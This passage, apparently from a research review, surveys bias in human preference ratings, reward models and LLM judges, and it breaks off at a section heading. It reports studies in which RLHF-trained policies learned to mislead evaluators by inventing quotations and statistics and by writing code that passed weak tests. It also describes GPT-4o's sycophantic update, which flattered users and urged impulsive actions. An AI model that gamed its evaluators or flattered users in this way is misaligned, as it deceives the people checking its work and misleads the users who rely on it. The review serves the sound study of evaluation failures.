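Confident wording is one possible source of bias in human ratings. In the first part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality while a separate group marked errors. They estimated that refusals lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and answers that misrepresented information in the request lowered it much less.

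For the second part, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 outputs with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Because the instructions could change the real number of errors as well as the tone, the three researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68, but the researchers note that the direction of causation is unclear, because good answers may simply sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' error counts is better evidence of bias,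 although the researchers were checking their own hypothesis and say their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

Human raters also tend to favor answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using only those features predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped an answer win, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

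In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user with an explanation and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers had no internet access and did not hold the belief themselves, so flattery could not easily explain a preference for the false reply. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher than the explained correction in 45% of cases. The test was severe because each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

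Researchers have often cited this work for the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revises that claim by considering whether the user was right. An LLM judge rated how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. In HH-RLHF, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

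Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits that description, with a gap of 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Chatbot Arena does not fit it, because the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones, so voters favoured agreement most in a case where a good adviser would object. In Community Alignment the corresponding gap was −2.3. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers, instructions and raters, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it does rule out a single fixed human preference for flattery. A small average gap also does not guarantee a small effect, since in the formal account of sycophancy the drift depends on the gap for each prompt.

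A rater's condition while working might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distress changes what people reward. They replace the single preference probability of the Bradley-Terry model with an average over states $s$:

$$\bar{p}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

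Here $\sigma$ is the function that converts a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose rested raters prefer an instantly reassuring reply to a measured one 40% of the time, strained raters prefer it 70% of the time, and half of all judgements are made under strain. Overall, raters prefer the reassuring reply 55% of the time, so the reward model learns to favour reassurance. High agreement between raters would not rule out this error, because raters who work the same shifts may be strained at the same time.

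This is so far a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions and an audit procedure for testing it, but report no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content rather than those who rank chatbot answers. Preference datasets seldom include the information an audit would need, such as a rater's workload, breaks and the material they saw earlier in the day.

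### When people cannot check the answer

The crowdworkers who struggled with hard misconceptions were judging fixed answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make more mistakes when judging a policy's answers after it has trained on a reward that imitates human judgement. The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could count the mistakes.

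In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder models with about 7 billion parameters. They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

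They then recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. The study sampled 250 questions per task, and the human work took 150 hours.

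| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators approved more answers mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise in wrong answers accepted.

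The evaluators worked about as hard in both conditions. Readers used their full three minutes in each, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each case, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

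The trained reading policy invented more plausible quotations and statistics than the earlier policy did, and it stopped arguing for one option and then the other. The programming policy wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier policy's program.

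Part of this is bias, since a fluent argument or an official-looking figure persuaded people when it should not have. The larger part is probably a limit on what they could check. Reading a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) in three minutes would require about five times normal reading speed. An evaluator who cannot find the relevant paragraph has to rely on the argument, even if they know that arguments can mislead. Similarly, a few simple tests of a program miss a fault that appears only with large inputs. Other people, who had enough time, supplied the answers to the reading questions, so the limit depends on working conditions as well as human ability.

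The programming result is less surprising than the reading result, because Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitated superficial checking. The imitation was realistic, since the reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was close to the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). It is unclear whether the findings apply to current models, which are far more capable than the ones studied. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to find.

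### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

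The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

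OpenAI has not published its weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward takes two points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds three. If feedback makes up 10% of the total weight, the answer loses 1.5 points overall and training discourages flattery. At 50%, it gains half a point and training encourages flattery. The effect reverses at 40%, even though neither signal has changed.

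OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so, like the new reward, it would favour a more flattering model if users gave flattery a thumbs-up.

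The two posts establish that OpenAI added the new reward, that its release tests did not stop the update and that it withdrew the model within days. They establish much less about the cause. The earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The later one gives an early assessment that several changes may each have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. Neither post reports how much sycophancy rose or compares versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Such a comparison, with everything else held fixed, would show how much the new reward contributed, but outsiders cannot repeat the training run. The case is therefore consistent with the controlled studies but cannot confirm their explanation.

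### What only people can supply

Human preference is still the only reward source that directly records what users want. A reward model or an LLM judge can predict that a nurse considering law school would prefer a short answer, but only she can confirm it. OpenAI describes even the thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Disagreements over layout and taste also help a developer who wants to serve different users differently.

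Experts can also tell what an answer has left out. The GPT-4o testers sensed a problem that did not show up in the automated evaluations or the A/B test. In *EuroExec*, experts wrote 413 questions from cases in their own careers, each with a checklist of what a good answer must cover. The best model's answers met 61.9% of the requirements on average. For 33 of the questions, the experts also wrote their own answers, which met 94.9%. Two other experts, who did not know which answers were human, ranked the human answer first 74% of the time.

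The comparison favours the human answers in two ways. The experts who wrote them also wrote the checklists, and they revised their questions, about 30 times on average, until a language model failed to meet more than 60% of the requirements. The blind rankings are less affected by the first problem, and they still show a clear preference for the experts' work.

Arnal and colleagues also had an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score the same answers. Its rankings correlated with an individual expert's at 0.47 (Kendall's τ), compared with 0.34 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the judge's exaggerated scores, which were too high for the best models and too low for the worst, but stretching the scores cannot raise Kendall's τ, which depends only on order. More likely, the judge's ranking was closer to the experts' average than a typical expert's was. The judge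 also put all six models in the same overall order as the experts, but it used checklists the experts had written. The experts had about five hours to assess the six answers to each question, whereas the readers in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes per answer.

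## Tests for bias in reward models and LLM judges

The LLM judge in *EuroExec* ranked six models in the same order as the human experts, but such agreement does not show why a judge prefers an answer. If better answers also tend to be longer, a judge that mostly rewards length will often agree with people. To separate the effect of quality from that of a feature like length, researchers change one feature of an answer, try to keep its quality the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

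Zheng and colleagues introduced several of these tests in 2023. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased copy above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

### Twelve features, one at a time

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 12 features, including length, formatting, confident wording and citations. Zhou and colleagues start from pairs of answers in HelpSteer3 for which human annotators had chosen the better one. For features of writing style, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. In their example for citations, the wrong answer claims that 0.11 is greater than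 0.9 and refers to an invented book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the rewritten answers, and Zhou and colleagues drop any pair on which it disagrees with the human choice.

They measure the effect with a bias sensitivity rate:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{correct}}}$$

$N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of original pairs on which the judge picks the better answer, and $N_{\text{flipped}}$ is the number of those on which it picks the worse answer after the change. A judge that gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong after the change, has a rate of 25%. The table gives the percentage rates for ten of the 18 judges. Reward models score one answer at a time, so the position test does not apply to them.

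| Judge | Type | Length | Format | Position | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | LLM judge | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | LLM judge | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | LLM judge | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
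| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model | 12.5 | 22.2 | – | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | reward model | 22.2 | 46.8 | – | 20.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 21.4 | 50.2 | – | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 38.2 | 35.2 | – | 23.3 |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about judges built on the strongest models of 2026. The rates probably also overstate bias somewhat. A noisy judge reverses some verdicts even when its input stays the same, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Some rewrites may also affect quality. Concreteness is one of the 12 features, for example, and removing specific details from a good answer can make it worse.

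### Position

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two similar answers to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. But the judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of identical answers and found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Soumik also tested the judges on a harder case, 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first answer 214 times and the second 174 times. When Soumik counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders, wins for the first answer fell by 34 and wins for the second by 8. Wins for the first answer fell more for all five judges, which suggests a mild preference for the first answer that the identical pairs did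 not reveal.

Zhou and colleagues also tested judges on ordinary pairs of answers, moving the better answer from first place to second. After the move, Kimi-K2-Instruct reversed a quarter of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-8B reversed nearly half. The test measures only a preference for the first position, so a judge that favours the second would appear unbiased.

### Length

To test for length bias, Soumik built 50 pairs of answers in which one answer elaborates on the other without adding facts. The longer answers average 178 words and the shorter ones 64. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table also gives the results of a similar test for formatting bias.

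| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Claude's score reflects a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, and it rose to +0.06 when Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The results are stronger evidence that the size of the bias varies between models than that Claude reliably prefers shorter answers.

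In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so they can recognise when extra length adds useful content. A flat length penalty would lower the scores of thorough answers as well as padded ones.

There is also no single correct weight to give length. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and verbosity. Greater verbosity correlated positively with the reference labels' preferences in the Nectar dataset and negatively in PPE Best-of-K. Judges also differ in how much weight they give to qualities they perceive alike. In one case, 19 judges all found the same one of two home-workout plans more specific, but they split 8 to 11 over which plan was better overall.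 If annotators in the target group like detail, a judge that rewards detail is biased only when it rewards detail more than they value it.

### Format

Soumik's format test compares the same content in Markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, and in plain prose, and shows each version in both positions. It produced the largest bias for every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, whose format and length scores were close. The preference depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown in every mathematics pair, but in creative writing they scored only +0.25 and 0, respectively, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45.

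Headings and bullets may make a technical answer easier to read, so Soumik compared the judges' preference for Markdown with people's. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose Markdown 57% of the time on 30 pairs. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The gap between the annotators and the four judges is large, but there were only two annotators, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

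The same kind of bias appears much smaller in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, where formatting reversed 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. The two tests used different models and different tasks. Soumik's pairs have equal content, so even a slight preference for Markdown can decide the verdict. In the pairs used by Zhou and colleagues, the formatted answer is also worse, so the preference has to outweigh a real difference in quality. A policy's rollouts can resemble either kind of pair. When the policy answers a prompt about equally well every time, format may decide most of the ranking.

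### Self-preference

A judge may pick its own answer because of bias or because the answer is better. Zheng and colleagues could not tell which explained their results. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, but both also favoured some other models, and the data were limited.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by comparing the judge with a panel. Suppose $\delta$ is the true quality gap between the judge's answer and a rival's, $b$ is the bonus the judge gives itself, and $\sigma$ converts a score difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Their measure is

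$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b)] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta)]$$

The first term is the win rate the judge gives itself. The second is the win rate it gets from a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which stand in for an unbiased judge. For example, the panel gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, so it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing Qwen's verdicts with Llama's alone would have suggested self-preference.

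Most of the larger judges tested still had a small positive bias towards their own answers. In comparisons against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored its own answers 2.6 percentage points higher than the panel did. The gap was 4.8 points for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.6 points for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. QwQ's gap is small partly because the panel already gave it a 92.4% win rate, and the same bias adds fewer points when the win rate is near 100%. The bias raised the odds of winning by about 9% for QwQ, 12% for Qwen and 21% for the distilled model.

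Chen and colleagues also report that smaller models favour themselves far more than larger ones, with scores of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Poor judging ability could produce the same pattern. If the panel gave the 0.5B model 8% of wins against a far stronger rival, a judge choosing at random would pick it half the time and score 42 points without any favouritism. The panel is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%.

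Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compare only answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often each model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which neither answer was its own.

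Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, giving a bias of +0.307. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226 and Grok-4-Fast +0.035. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score, −0.229, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

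Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs of answers with a clear difference in quality, because a model that can't judge quality may appear unbiased. Seven of the 20 models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking at 51%, chose the better answer less than 80% of the time, so their bias scores mean little. The prompt required a single-letter answer, which may have handicapped models that normally reason before they reply.

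Yang and colleagues overstate what the baseline removes when they say that it cancels general preferences for style. By their definition, each outside pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so a judge with a firm favourite in every pair would have a baseline score of 0.5 whatever its tastes. Subtracting the baseline corrects for indecision, but a judge that both likes and writes bullet points would still appear to favour itself. The measure of quality is also uncertain, because it depends on two LLM judges. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with human experts on whether a pair was equal in quality 79.8% of the time.

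Chen and colleagues provide evidence that shared style matters. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of both models in a pair in one common style, the measured bias fell by more than half, from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The two studies found effects of different sizes partly because a bonus matters most when answers are equally good, and Yang and colleagues tested only such answers. Under GRPO, a fixed bonus for the judge's own family would cancel out because all the rollouts come from one policy, but a preference for the judge's own style would still affect training if some rollouts resemble that style more than others. Self-preference also affects any benchmark on which a judge compares policies from different families.

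### Reward models on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

According to Zhou and colleagues, the best reward models resist superficial changes about as well as the best LLM judges. The two Skywork V2 models they tested, each with about 8 billion parameters, had an overall rate of 11.4%, while the other five reward models ranged from 20.6% to 26.6%. They attribute the lower rate to larger and cleaner preference data, although the models also differ in other ways.

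They also found that reward models reacted strongly to statements of identity. Adding a statement such as "I am black" to the start of the better answer made one reward model reverse 55.0% of its correct verdicts. This may not reflect racial bias, since a judge could reasonably mark down a chatbot's answer for such an irrelevant opening. A control with an equally irrelevant but neutral opening would help separate the two explanations.

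RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect a subtle error despite differences in style. Each prompt has a correct answer and one with a small mistake, and each answer comes in a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version in Markdown. The hardest comparisons put the short correct answer against the detailed wrong one. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

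Zhou and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary preference data. The models ranked 69.8% and 67.3% of RM-Bench pairs correctly. Qwen3-8B, used as an LLM judge without further training, scored 61.7%. These figures are not directly comparable because the LLM judge had to pick the better response with the pair shown in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25% for the judge, compared with 50% for a reward model.

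Superficial patterns in the test pairs can make these scores misleading. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran 50 LLM judges on pairs from RewardBench 2. The judges picked the better answer 62.0% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on some of the labels, using only length, picked it 96% of the time. A reward model that had learned the same length pattern would therefore do well on these pairs without judging quality. Cao and colleagues report a similar problem with the pairs they took from RM-Bench, where clear differences in style made the labels highly predictable. The full RM-Bench avoids this problem because correct and incorrect answers appear equally often in every style, but a subset of its pairs may not.

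### Remedies and their side effects

Judging both orders doubles the cost, and its benefit depends on how conflicting verdicts are handled. Soumik recorded them as ties, which raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, the same rule lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. People had declared a tie in 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs, whereas every LLMBar pair has a winner, so each tie there counts as an error. Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the two verdicts instead. Mean accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 62.5%, but accuracy on LLMBar fell from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the position bias had been hiding some of the length bias. A tie does less harm in a reward than in these tests, since it withholds a training signal without reversing it.

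Changing the judge's prompt is easy but can replace one bias with another. Asking for step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also moved GPT-4o's length score from a near-neutral −0.04 to +0.26. In a comparison by Mukherjee and Sitaram, telling judges to ignore length and position raised accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%, only slightly more than averaging over both response orders did.

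To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the overall winner. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across four models with a strong bias towards themselves. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three.

Bias-aware training, a method from Zhou and colleagues, trains a judge on deliberately misleading examples. GPT-4o writes bad answers that have a feature such as confident wording, and training rewards the judge for preferring the good answer. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training, in per cent. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct.

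| Judge trained | Bias sensitivity, ordinary → bias-aware | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | 20.7 → 10.8 | 53.4 → 49.7 | 61.8 → 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 33.3 → 12.2 | 60.9 → 58.3 | 69.8 → 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 31.2 → 9.3 | 60.6 → 56.6 | 67.3 → 70.1 |

The bias fell by 48% in the LLM judge and by 63% and 70% in the two reward models, while scores on JudgeBench fell by about three to four points. The training may have overcorrected. The Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the original pairs but on 83.7% of the pairs with misleading features, and a judge that had learned to ignore those features should do about equally well on both. In the training data and in most of the tests, the added feature always belongs to the worse answer, so a judge can score higher by penalising it. Such a judge would mark down a good answer for citing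 a real source. The filter that removed doubtful pairs may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

Mukherjee and Sitaram leave the judge unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human preferences from the judge's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while reaching a verdict. On LLMBar, the verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both answer orders, were right 45.6% of the time, and the probe was right 84.6% of the time. Part of this gain came from length, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on LLMBar. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

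The probe helps much less when surface features are not the main problem. On JudgeBench it scored 54.8%, against 54.5% for the order-averaged verdict, and on HH-RLHF it did slightly worse than the verdict. It gave no advantage on two tests in which the judge scores a single answer against a rubric. In a separate experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the internal direction that carried length bias, which lowered the bias score from 0.41 to −0.11 but did not change agreement with human labels.

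The probe also needs access to the judge's weights and human labels for the kind of data it will grade. That data changes as the policy trains, so a developer might have to collect new labels and refit the probe during the run.

Cao and colleagues instead keep a judge's verdicts on the 87 attributes and fit new weights to human or benchmark labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding the predictable RM-Bench pairs, the gain was 3.99 points. The full method takes 174 judge calls per pair, two for each attribute, although a version with six attributes needs only 12. New weights cannot correct the attribute verdicts. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

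### Fixed answers and a policy that searches

All of these tests score a fixed set of answers. Training keeps changing a policy's answers to raise the score, so the policy can learn to make errors that are rare or absent in a fixed set. The sycophancy test by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to training because each false reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, but no policy learned from the scores.

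Testing one feature at a time can also miss the effect of combining features. Suppose a good answer deserves one point more than a bad one, and a judge adds 0.4 points each for padding, Markdown and confident wording. No single feature is enough to put the bad answer ahead, so the judge passes all three tests. But a bad answer with all three features gains 1.2 points and outscores the good one. A policy can learn this combination even if nobody tested it, and it can also find features nobody listed.

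A bias can also matter less in training than in a test. For example, a bonus for Markdown cancels out under GRPO if every rollout uses Markdown. A test on fixed answers from other models does not measure how much the policy's own answers vary in features like this.

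## Tests of judging ability where the right answer is known

Researchers who test for bias try to hold the quality of an answer fixed. Whether a judge can recognise quality is a separate question, and human preferences are a poor way to answer it. Two experts in *EuroExec* agreed on about 67% of pairs, so when a judge contradicts one of them, either the judge or the expert could be wrong. When the right answer is known, researchers can count the judge's mistakes, such as approving an answer of 1,800 when the correct figure is 180.

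The drawback is that these tests use exam questions, programs and calculations, while the judge will eventually grade essays and advice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of content validity, a social science term for whether a measurement covers every relevant aspect of what it claims to measure. A test of correctness covers only one aspect of a good essay. Its results can be applied to open-ended tasks only by inference. Essays and advice contain facts and inferences, so a judge that misses a wrong figure in a finance exercise will probably miss it in financial advice too. That reasoning doesn't extend to tact, proportion or originality.

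### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from questions in existing tests with answer keys. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so differences in style give the judge little help. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42).

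Training makes a similar selection. GRPO learns only from prompts whose rollouts receive different scores, and where correctness matters most, those are the prompts that the policy gets right only some of the time.

The table gives scores in per cent for five judges, all with a prompt that tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Programming | Overall |
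|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The last score is the highest in the paper's 2025 revision. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current judges may score higher. The differences between subjects are more likely to last. Raising o3-mini's reasoning setting from low to high added 20 points on reasoning questions but less than five on knowledge questions. Thinking for longer can help a judge solve a logic puzzle, but it does not supply facts the judge never learned.

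GPT-4o's results are further above chance than Tan and colleagues suggest when they call them only slightly better than random guessing. The judge must pick the better answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% for a reward model. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself, as an LLM judge, scored 40.9%. If both guess at random whenever they cannot tell which answer is better, the reward model could tell in about 25% of pairs and the LLM judge in about 21%. That gap is much smaller than the gap in scores, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that a specialised verifier built from a weak model can judge a stronger one.

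A judge's score also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 7.7 points on pairs of GPT-4o's answers. When Tan and colleagues built 270 pairs from Claude's answers, Claude's score fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o scored 53.9%. Each model was weaker, relative to the other, at judging its own answers. This is a concern for a policy that grades its own rollouts, as Kimi K2 does.

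JudgeBench is small and omits some kinds of reasoning, such as common sense, so Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, built ReasoningJudgeBench, a broader set of 1,483 pairs. They also found that when the two answers were swapped, judges reversed their verdicts more often on harder tasks, which they interpret as guessing. Some of the position bias in other tests may therefore come from judges being unable to tell which answer is better.

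### Judging questions the judge got wrong

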